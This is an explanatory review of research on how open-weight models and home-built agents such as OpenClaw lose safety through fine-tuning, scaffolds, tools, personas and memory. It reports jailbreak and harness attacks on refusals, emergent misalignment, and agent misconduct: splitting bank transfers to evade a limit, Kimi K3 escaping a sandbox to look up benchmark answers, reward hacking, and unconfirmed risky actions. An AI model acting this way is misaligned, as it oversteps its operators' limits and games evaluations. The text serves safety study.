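Fine-tuning can only remove the refusals that safety training added, and some models refuse little to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone had altered it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, writes that safeguards barely impeded its evaluations of recent open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused. A joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), likewise found that Kimi K3's safeguards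 did not stop it attempting offensive cyber work. For hacking at least, an unmodified open model may differ less from an uncensored one than the labels suggest.

A willing answer may still be wrong. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore tried to measure willingness and knowledge separately. They took models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and estimated what they call effective dangerous capability:

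effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference in a model's accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate before and after someone removes its safeguards. Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on sensitive science that the model gets right, and the compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. For example, if a large model has 70% accuracy and removal raises its compliance rate from 10% to 90% without changing what it knows, the product rises from 0.07 to 0.63, a gap of 0.56. For a small model with 30% accuracy, the same change in compliance would raise the product from 0.03 to 0.27, a gap of 0.24.

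In the real measurements, the gap also widened as models grew. One of the removal methods largely preserved the quality of answers to ordinary questions. The estimate is rough, especially for small models, because guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 25%. Still, the trend makes sense, since a model with more knowledge can reveal more once it stops refusing. The trend also means that removing refusals exposes less knowledge in a model that fits on one graphics card than in a leading open model that runs on a rack of servers.

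### Accidental loss

In 2023 Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. They then found that fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened refusals, though less. Users could therefore no longer reasonably assume that a developer's safety training would survive fine-tuning on innocent material.

Later studies support this. Hossain and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. They picked the most harmful variation in both cases, so a typical hobby project would probably do less damage than 0.35 suggests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in audio models, which people use to build voice assistants.

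The choice of fine-tuning examples affects a model's safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues searched ordinary training data for harmless examples that the model represented internally in much the same way as harmful ones. Fine-tuning on those examples made the model less safe, though an operator reading them would see nothing wrong.

A home operator might well fine-tune a model to give an agent a consistent character, but none of these experiments trained a model on a persona. The results give some reason to expect that fine-tuning would weaken the model's safety training if the transcripts show a character who goes along with whatever the user proposes, because training on them reinforces agreeableness, which conflicts with refusing. Transcripts in which the character sometimes says no might do less harm. Writing the persona in SOUL.md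 instead does not change the weights, so it cannot weaken safety training in this way, though it may change the agent's behaviour in other ways.

Safety can also suffer without further training. Casper and colleagues list quantization and the merging of several models among the changes known to impair it. Quantization stores a model's weights at fewer bits so that the model can fit on home hardware. The loss of safety in an ordinary 4-bit copy would have to be measured for each model, but few operators would think of such a copy as a modified model.

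### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code without telling the user about the flaws. The models then gave malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the wider misbehaviour did not appear, even though the code was just as insecure. The models had apparently learned from the circumstances in which they wrote the code.

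*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a larger open model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after fine-tuning on risky financial material, up from 0%. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried to repair the model by adjusting its internal activity while it answered. This raised its honesty score above the original level, but 20.8% to 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned, depending on the method.

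According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, even when the training changes very little of the model. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model may answer one test question badly and another well. They could partly predict which questions it would answer badly from the original model's internal activity on the same questions. So the narrow training seems to bring out existing tendencies that vary with the subject.

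*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment on the cause. After narrow training, 27.7% of 2,100 answers were broadly misaligned. The researchers had identified a component of the model's internal activity that existed before the training and seemed to correspond to a persona (a character the model can adopt). When they repeated the training with this component blocked, none of the answers were misaligned. Blocking a random component of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona component to the original model, without the narrow training, also produced misaligned answers, and adding more of it produced more of them.

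One interpretation is that a model learns many characters from its training text, some of them malicious. When it is then trained to write insecure code, becoming more like a malicious character is an easy way to fit the examples, and that character also has opinions on other subjects. The experiment is good evidence that the component matters in the models tested, but researchers still disagree about why narrow training generalises so widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* argues that differences between training set-ups have kept them from testing the rival explanations against each other.

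The benchmark in that paper measures how far fine-tuning moves a model from its starting point on eight kinds of misbehaviour, and compares each harmful training set with a harmless one of matching form. These comparisons are meant to keep researchers from blaming fine-tuning for faults the model already had, or mistaking a general loss of ability for misalignment.

Home operators risk downloading a coding or trading assistant that someone else fine-tuned on flawed examples. An operator might test it on code, find it competent, and connect it to email. Further training on harmless examples may not fully fix such a model. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), the misalignment score of a model that works with images fell from 95 to 55 after corrective training, but its answer was still judgmental and stereotyped. However, these experiments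 used examples chosen to be bad, so their rates don't show how common the problem is among the models people download.

### Why most of the safety survived in one agent study

Plaut expected agents to lose their safety training as chat models do. The study used a benchmark of 144 multi-step tasks in which another model simulates the results of the agent's tool calls. Most of the requests are legitimate but omit information the agent needs to act safely. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B first tried to make the change without looking at the records and failed. It then read the records, guessed a dose of 1,500 milligrams and entered it. A judge model scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

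Surprisingly, the open models were not very safe to begin with. All 19 that Plaut tested tended to act at the first opportunity instead of finding out what they needed to know. One of the two judges gave them safety scores from 1.23 to 1.80, compared with 2.62 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The older GPT-4o mini scored only 1.54, so the difference may depend more on how recent the training is than on whether the weights are open.

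Plaut therefore took four of the open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4, which has 14 billion parameters), trained them to be safer on these tasks, and then trained them again to be more helpful. The measure of what survived is

persistence = (S₂ − H) / (S₁ − H)

Here S₁ is the safety score after safety training alone, S₂ is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training, and H is the score after helpfulness training alone. For example, if S₁ were 2.5, H 1.5 and S₂ 2.34, persistence would be 0.84. The average across the four models was also 0.84, hence the figure of 84%. This average held for both strengths of training that Plaut tried, though individual results ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When the order was reversed, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived the later safety training.

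This differs from the chat studies mainly because "safety" means something different. In the chat studies, a safe model refuses harmful requests, and training for helpfulness directly discourages refusal by rewarding answers. In Plaut's tasks, a safe agent usually looks something up or asks before it acts, which still allows it to be quite helpful. Plaut suggests that a model trained for safety may already be close to a good strategy for helpfulness, so the second round of training would change it little. The overlap between safety and helpfulness can't be complete, because across all the training runs the models that gained safety tended to lose helpfulness, and none learned the strategies that score well on both.

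Plaut cites three studies from 2025 in which agents lost safety through further training or simple attacks, so the use of agents does not explain the result. All three studies defined safety as declining harmful requests. The starting point also matters, because the chat studies tested developers' safety training, while Plaut tested training that the study itself had just added with tasks from the same benchmark as the later tests. The 84% figure therefore does not show that refusals trained in by a developer would survive.

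Plaut's study used harmless training and did not try to remove the models' safety training. Its results should therefore be compared with cases where safety training is lost by accident, in which chat models also keep some of their refusals. Plaut has not ruled out that the results arose because the helpfulness training did not work very well. The study used one training method and one benchmark, and none of its four models was near the state of the art. Even so, it gives some hope that an operator who trains an agent to be careful could later train it for other work without starting again.

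### Making open weights harder to misuse

One response is to train a model so that later changes damage its safety less. Developers of these tamper-resistant methods often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update to the weights. Casper and colleagues found that the best of these methods withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the same limit. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so it is unclear whether a method that worked as advertised would stop a determined attacker.

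Hossain and colleagues tested seven such defences on three models. Most left the average score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the score for an undefended model. TAR, one of the better ones, reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. TAR's inventors released a version of that Llama model that did better in the worst case, but its accuracy on the knowledge test had dropped from about 45% to about 18% before any tampering. Some of that drop came from answering in the wrong format.

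The results were more encouraging against weaker tampering. When Hossain and colleagues limited the length of the attack and the share of harmful examples, and tuned a defence called Booster to resist it, the score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. On another model, the same approach lowered it only from 0.56 to 0.41. Another defence reduced the harm caused by ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Tamper resistance may therefore help operators who want to keep a model's refusals while training it for something else, but at present it does little against people who want to remove the refusals.

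Developers also tend not to know how well their defences would work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers should assess the whole range of variants that others could make from a model, not only the version they release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release.

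Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the main training run, so that the model has less knowledge for anyone to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. They still did poorly on questions about this biology after 10,000 steps of training on it, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning had no effect on them either, although it quickly undid a rival defence that suppresses knowledge after the model has learned it.

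Filtering protects only by limiting what the model knows, so a filtered model could still use a scientific paper containing the answer if someone supplied it. A persistent agent with a web browser can find such papers itself, so filtering protects less once the model is inside an agent. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the person could have used the same search tool without the model, which limits how much help the agent adds. None of the defences they tried, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

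Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering training data works best on whole fields of science and has no lasting effect on simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. This is plausible because a model has to learn facts about viruses from data, whereas any model that follows instructions can follow harmful ones. They consider it an open question whether filtering would work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

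Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, by filtering its training data. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises but kept general coding. On a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. Filtering thus doubled the share of failures, but the model could still solve most of the tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. Much of the hacking skill probably comes with being good at programming.

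The filtering met Moonshot's stated goal of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which people could already download, scored 85.7% on the same test. The filtered Kimi scored lower than that, but the unfiltered version did not. The comparison doesn't show how much further training it would take to restore the missing skill, or whether an agent running on Kimi would hack something its operator never asked it to.

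### Refusals and goals

Removing a model's refusals makes misuse easier, but it does not by itself give the model a new aim. If an operator asks an uncensored model to sort mail, which the original model would not have refused to do either, there is no obvious reason for the model to send the mail to the wrong place.

Betley and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with models that other researchers had trained to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code models showed much more misalignment in their answers to ordinary questions, but still refused many harmful requests. An operator who judged misalignment only by counting refusals would have wrongly concluded that the insecure-code models were better aligned.

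Models with intact safety training can also go wrong in ways that refusals do not address. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online. The agent that guessed the metformin dose was also an unmodified model. The request was legitimate, so the agent had no reason to refuse, but it was not cautious enough to ask before guessing.

The two problems can still occur together, because some methods of removing refusals train the model on malicious answers, which may also make it behave badly in other ways. Removing refusals also takes away some of the operator's protection. An agent that would refuse to write malware for its owner may also refuse when the instruction comes from a stranger's email, though refusals would not help against a request that looks innocent, such as forwarding a file.

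It is much harder to say how often uncensored agents cause harm that nobody requested. Hossain and colleagues scored answers to questions, as did Dombrowski and colleagues, and Plaut tested agents but did not remove any model's refusals. A Wired reporter has tried a modified model as a personal agent, but one trial is not enough to estimate how often such harm occurs.

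## Experiments on scaffolds, personas and memory

An operator who doesn't change a model's weights still chooses the software around it, its persona and what it remembers. Researchers can vary any one of these while keeping the model fixed, which makes each easier to test than a finished agent. Unfortunately, the experiments that most resemble a home-built agent tend to measure tone or self-description. Experiments that measure safety directly mostly use scaffolds that few people run at home.

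### Whether a scaffold changes behaviour by itself

The largest test is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which collected 60,112 scored answers from six leading models. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the multi-agent scaffold, several agents work on the same question. Map-reduce splits a question into pieces, sends them to separate "worker" calls and combines the results in a final call.

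ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance to count as no difference. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more bad answer for every 14 questions.

Much of that drop seems to be an artifact of formatting. Many of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually left the answer options out of what it sent to the workers. The workers replied as if the question were open-ended, and the final call had to turn their replies into one of the options. Gringras found that switching the same question between multiple-choice and open-ended formats could by itself move scores by about 5 to 20 points. The 7.3-point drop is therefore weak evidence that scaffolding makes a model less safe, and better evidence that a scaffold can lose part of its input unnoticed. Such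 a loss would matter more if the missing part were a rule, and OpenClaw can lose rules in a similar way when it cuts an overlong workspace file.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, found much larger effects. They put four of OpenAI's GPT models into five harnesses built for scientific work and gave them 50 requests to make a chemical compound more harmful, for example more toxic or corrosive. They sent each request three times and counted a failure if any reply gave real help. GPT-5.2 on its own failed on 2% of the direct requests. It failed on 20% in ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent, but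 its rate did not change in STELLA. The table gives the change in percentage points for every combination of model and harness.

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

Newer models are still vulnerable in a harness, despite the results in the last column. Lee and colleagues also ran an automated attack that keeps rewording a request based on the model's earlier replies. It succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-6-Luna alone and on 8% to 30% when the model was in a harness. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. STELLA, which had looked harmless on direct requests, raised it by 52 percentage points.

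These findings are compatible with those of Gringras because the two studies measured different things. Gringras mostly tested how models answer questions they should answer, whereas Lee and colleagues tested whether models refuse requests they should refuse. To refuse, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful, which could be harder when a harness presents the request as routine laboratory work or breaks it into technical steps. This explanation is a guess, since Lee and colleagues have not yet worked out which parts of the harnesses cause the change.

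Averaging also explains some of the contrast. The mean rise across all 20 combinations in the table is 9.5 points, but it falls to 3.5 without DrugAgent. Most scaffolds may have little effect on most models, while a few combinations produce large rises. An operator runs only one combination, and neither study included OpenClaw, so the results are a reason to test the agent but not a reliable estimate of how it will behave.

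### From answering to acting

Giving a model tools may matter more than how a scaffold arranges its reasoning. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested this in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* with two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. Only Mistral is small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card.

The models worked in a simulated bank that limited transfers to $1,000 each and prohibited splitting a payment to get around the limit. They received the same prompts and rules with and without a tool for making transfers. When a user asked for a $2,000 transfer and called it an internal correction, a model without the tool refused and cited the limit, but the same model with the tool sent two payments of $1,000.

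Llama never recommended breaking the rules when it could only write text. With the tool, it broke them or tried to in 63% of ordinary scenarios and in 85% of those that described the transfer ambiguously, for example as an internal adjustment. When Mistral could only write text, it gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of scenarios, depending on the kind. With the tool, it committed no violations in the ordinary scenarios but did in 76% of the ambiguous ones.

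A limitation of the experiment is that it compares advice with action, since a model without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer even if it is inclined to. Yu and colleagues also wrote the scenarios as stress tests, and both models are old. Still, the result fits Plaut's finding that open models in an agent tend to act at the first opportunity. It also shows why an operator should not judge a local model's caution by chatting with it.

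In scenarios that required some arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer 82% of the time when the software blocked such transfers. When the software allowed them, it completed one 41% of the time. If a sandbox blocks every attempt, an operator who checks only for damage would not discover the behavior without reading the logs or loosening the sandbox.

### What a persona file changes

The persona file is the part of an agent that operators customize most freely. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured its effects outside a simulation in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, running 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post and comment. Each agent woke about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions in all. One agent kept OpenClaw's default files. Four had a different SOUL.md, four a different model, and four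 a different AGENTS.md, which changed how freely they could act and whether they kept memories.

Personality had the widest effect. The default agent averaged 92 words per post or comment, while an agent called Explainer averaged 261 and one called Oracle averaged 9. Changing the model gave averages from 96 to 216 words, and changing the operating rules gave averages from 66 to 93. An agent called Contrarian used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent.

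These results show that agents follow their persona files, but this is not very informative when a file directly requests the behavior, as Oracle's did by telling it to speak rarely. The message that woke the persona agents also reminded them to act "per your SOUL.md personality". The agents in the model comparison got no such reminder, which probably widened the gap. Each persona had only one agent, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences.

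The experiment also provides almost no evidence about safety. Two of the agents had instructions to check every action for accuracy, safety and validity before taking it, but Wilson and colleagues did not measure whether these checks prevented anything harmful. They counted words, questions, disagreements and the communities each agent visited. The agent that had these checks but no memory visited 11 communities, more than any other. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this was because it had no memory from which to form habits. If so, a memory setting that the operator chose for another reason can outweigh an instruction meant to restrain the agent.

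Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *CONTRA*, went straight to the harmful cases. They asked whether an ordinary-looking OpenClaw configuration, with no attacker and no bad instruction, could lead an agent to do something dangerous. For each of 473 popular skills, a model listed a few harmful actions that the skill made possible. An automated search then looked for a configuration that would produce each action:

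1. The search starts from a freshly installed OpenClaw agent and a harmless task.
2. A model proposes a realistic change to one file, such as a more forceful personality or a vaguer checklist. It may not ask for the harmful action or use tricks such as hidden instructions.
3. The agent runs with the changed file and simulated tools, and a judge model checks whether the harmful action occurred and how unsafe the run was.
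4. If it did not occur, the search saves the attempt and builds on the most promising ones, for up to 125 configurations.

The search succeeded for 39.2% of the 1,590 target actions, and for at least one action in 75.1% of the skills. One agent with a speaker-control skill raised the volume to an unsafe level. Successful configurations changed 2.5 files on average, and a separate judge considered 8.2% of them malicious after all.

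The 75.1% figure is a worst case found by search, so it doesn't measure how often an operator's own configuration is dangerous. It also depends heavily on Gemma4-31b, an unmodified open-weight model that acted as the agent, directed the search and judged most of the results, although its judgments matched those of human reviewers 98.5% of the time. Still, the search is a fair imitation of many operators each writing their own persona, checklist and user profile. If enough of them do this, some will arrive at bad combinations without searching for them.

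The kinds of failure are perhaps more useful than the rate. Agents sometimes interpreted a vague instruction in its most extreme sense, or made a mistake worse by trying to repair it. They often left conflicts between the user's instructions and the safety guidelines unresolved. Nöther and colleagues found that scheduled tasks led to unconfirmed actions more often than direct requests did. In the direct-request tests, a simulated user could answer questions and refuse permission, whereas an agent on a heartbeat could send a message but had to decide for itself when to stop. An agent whose real operator is asleep is in much the same position.

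### Whether the persona lasts

Most experiments so far tested agents soon after someone had configured them. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep their usual manner during long coding sessions. They collected 57 real sessions from volunteers, copied the conversation at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, while the original session continued undisturbed. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but answer "Python" and explain why after hours of debugging.

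A judge model scored each answer from 0 (no longer in the usual assistant manner) to 3 (fully in it). For comparison, the researchers asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

A positive gap means that the session's content, not just its length, changed the model's manner. Of 23 models tested on one representative session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Model families differed less consistently than one might expect, and four Anthropic models ranged from almost no gap to 0.83.

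The gap can be called drift because nobody decided on it, but it did not grow gradually. Some models changed almost at once, and across the 57 sessions the change was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. Compressing the conversation made no difference on average across 169 cases. Extracts from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that the models were adjusting to the general feel of technical work rather than to the cumulative effect of a particular history.

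The size of the effect is also in doubt. Over the full set of sessions, the main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165, but scores from five judge models differed even on the direction of the gap, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. The scores were more consistent on which models changed most. The 23-model comparison is also weaker because every model was given the same transcript of a Claude session, so for most of them the earlier replies came from another model.

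Saying that it likes Python does not make a model dangerous. The practical problem Ding and colleagues found was that some models added explanations or formatting when told to output only a single command. This could break a home-built agent whose output another program has to read. A short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models, although for formatting, a reminder that did not mention the assistant's identity worked just as well.

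In February 2026, the user of an OpenClaw agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, greeted it on the chat service Discord after a series of heartbeats (automatic check-ins). The agent referred to Paul as someone else and claimed that it could not send messages on Discord. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) tested and rejected the obvious explanation, that hours of heartbeats had worn the persona away.

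The fault was in Paul's gateway software, which passed the persona to the model when a session began but not when one resumed. Every later turn contained the conversation history without SOUL.md, the heartbeat instructions or the information about Discord. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way. None of 20 sessions failed when the software sent the persona every time, even after 15 heartbeats. Replaying the original incident with the persona in place didn't cause a failure either.

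Agents did not always lose the persona when they lost the persona text. After a conversation with a person, all 20 agents without the text continued as Paul, presumably because their earlier replies showed them how Paul behaved. When a single heartbeat replaced that conversation, the agent lost the persona in all ten sessions. A persistent agent left to itself is therefore more likely to lose its persona this way than one whose operator chats with it regularly.

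The failure could also be hard to notice. Eighteen agents seemed to recover after the user contradicted them, but when asked whom the user was talking to, only one still identified itself primarily as Paul. The other 17 identified themselves as Claude. The old software also deleted heartbeat acknowledgements from replies before delivering them, which would have hidden some failures completely.

Losing the other instructions in the missing text matters more than losing the name. If an operator had written "never email my clients" in SOUL.md, the agent would have lost that rule at the same moment, but kept its tools and continued to answer sensibly. OpenClaw now sends the persona on every turn by default, but the old behaviour remains available as a legacy setting, and installations that haven't been updated still have the fault.

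### Why restoring the persona file may not be enough

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that restoring an earlier version of an agent's persona file may not fix bad behaviour, because changes spread from one part of an agent to another. The framework divides an agent into five layers: the original training, the later safety and behaviour training, the persona file, memory, and any changes the agent makes to its own weights. A new persona affects what the agent does and therefore what it saves to memory, and those notes remain after the operator restores the old persona.

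Tallam scores how difficult each layer is to keep under control, which the paper calls its governance load:

g = mutation rate × downstream coupling × (1 − reversibility) / (observability + 0.05)

Mutation rate is how often the layer changes, and downstream coupling is how strongly those changes affect the agent's behaviour. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo them, and observability is how easily someone can see them. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the 0.05 keeps the result from becoming enormous when a layer is almost invisible. The paper offers these illustrative values:

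| Layer | Mutation rate | Coupling | Reversibility | Observability | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona file | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Agent's changes to its weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

For the persona file, the calculation is

1.00 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.95) / (1.00 + 0.05) = 0.025 / 1.05 ≈ 0.02

For memory, it is

0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) / (0.55 + 0.05) = 0.364 / 0.60 ≈ 0.61

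With these values, memory is about 25 times as hard to govern as the persona file, even though memory changes less often. An operator can read the whole persona file and restore an old copy in seconds. They can also read the memory file but may not be able to tell which of several hundred notes is causing a problem.

Tallam chose the values by judgement, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If the persona file's reversibility were 0.35, the same as memory's, its load would rise to 0.31, and memory would be only twice as hard to govern. So most of the difference between the two layers comes from the assumption that restoring a persona file undoes the change.

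Tallam tested this assumption on an agent running GPT-4.1 mini. Tallam edited the agent's persona, which was careful and open about uncertainty, to make it decisive, with few caveats. The agent then had a series of exchanges in which users praised speed and confidence, and it could save memories of these exchanges. Tallam then restored the original persona but kept the memories. The agent gave advice on five difficult decisions, such as whether to approve a suspicious payment, and a judge model scored how decisive its answers were from 1 to 7.

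The average score was 2.0 at baseline and 7.0 after the edit, with or without the memories. After Tallam restored the original persona, it fell only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

About two-thirds of the change survived the restoration. The judge's score for how well the answers matched the persona in place at the time also fell, from 7.0 to 3.6. Reading the agent's SOUL.md would have given the wrong impression of how it would behave.

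This is thin evidence for a general rule because it comes from one author, one model family and five tasks, and the judge came from the same family as the model it scored. One user message also asked the agent to remember that for this team "speed and momentum matter more than completeness", so an agent that stays brisk afterwards may simply be doing what its user wants. The experiment needed a control group of agents that kept the careful persona throughout and received the same user requests. If that group had also scored 5.4, the whole remaining change would have come from the users' preferences rather than the persona edit.

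Tallam then ran a ten-task pilot on two other small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and measured how far the text of the answers had moved from the baseline. This time the memory was a fixed set of technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. The restored agents' answers were again far from the baseline, but about as far as those of agents with the edited persona and no memory. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot does not separate a lasting effect of the edit from the effect of adding any text to the prompt. A larger study is meant to do so.

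In Paul's case, by contrast, putting the persona back into the prompt restored it in all ten sessions that Fraile Navarro tested. One difference is that Paul's history was consistent with the persona, whereas Tallam's agent had memories that conflicted with it. A reasonable guess is that restoring a persona file works well only when the agent's memory agrees with it. Under any of these explanations, it makes sense for an operator who restores a persona to review the memory file as well.

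### Agents that rewrite their own values

In the experiments above, a person changed the persona, but OpenClaw agents can also edit their own files. Wilson and colleagues locked SOUL.md to prevent the kind of personality drift they associate with the MJ Rathbun case, so their week on Moltbook gives no information about such drift.

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied self-editing directly. It placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where an agent dies if it runs out of water. The agents' starting characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each had a fixed copy of its original values and moral boundaries, and a current copy that it could revise. Once an agent had built up enough important memories, the software showed it both copies and prompted it to say whether it had changed.

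In nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 of them, was about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another agent revised its identity five times without completing a single trade. In one set of conditions, ruthless agents added a net nine boundaries, but that count overstates any moral improvement, because only one net addition protected anyone else once the researchers had merged near-duplicates and set aside statements about the agent itself.

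The prompt is a simpler explanation for these edits than a tendency of agents' values to develop this way without interference, because asking a model to compare an old and a new description of itself invites a story about personal growth. Claude's training may also favour language about honesty. Ng and colleagues had no group of agents without personas to help separate these influences. They recorded what the agents wrote about themselves but did not test whether the new boundaries changed what the agents did.

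Most agents didn't revise anything. In a separate test with shorter runs, only 8 of 75 did, and they did so more often when the software prompted them to reflect sooner. An operator can therefore influence how often an agent rewrites itself by changing the timing of these prompts, which has nothing to do with values. The desert agents also had a permanent copy of the original, a safeguard that a home-built agent may lack. If an OpenClaw agent overwrites SOUL.md and nobody has kept a backup, nobody can compare the new version with the old one.

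*L3M* (2026) describes a harness that gives each agent its own copy of a shared persona. The agent may edit its copy freely, but only a human command can change the shared original. This limits the spread of a bad edit, though it doesn't stop a single agent from drifting. The harness also records the exact prompt each agent received at the start, so someone can reconstruct what the agent was reading.

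An agent can also become less safe by learning from experience, even if it never edits its persona. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested self-improving agents before and after they built up memories of earlier work. On a benchmark of requests for harmful code, the agents became less safe once they could draw on strategies from past tasks. The study also found reward hacking, in which an agent pursues whatever counted as success before at the expense of what the user wants. In one service scenario, the agent's safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60, apparently because of particular experiences rather than a gradual decline.

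This is the most direct evidence here that ordinary memory can weaken safety training, since nobody altered the weights or attacked the agent. Even a sensible note on how to finish a task quickly may make the agent less likely to ask or refuse. A test at round 50 would have given no warning of the collapse at round 60. But this is a single example, and a home-built agent could need checks at quite different intervals.

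Maintaining an agent's memory can also introduce errors. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, warn that repeated summarizing may gradually distort facts. One summary might drop the "may" from "the landlord may raise the rent", for instance, and the next might give the increase as a reason to look for a new flat. They propose checking new memories against a preserved record before the agent relies on them, but have not tested this. False statements can also come from outside. An attacker may plant them, or the agent may simply come across them during a heartbeat, as *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) found with a January version of OpenClaw.

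### Months of running without supervision

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulates how agents might behave over periods equivalent to 3 to 18 months. In the simulation, drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and the decline accelerated. No real agents ran for those months, and the acceleration is a property of Rath's model. Other researchers, including Lam and colleagues, already cite the paper when discussing drift, so the figures may come to seem better established than they are.

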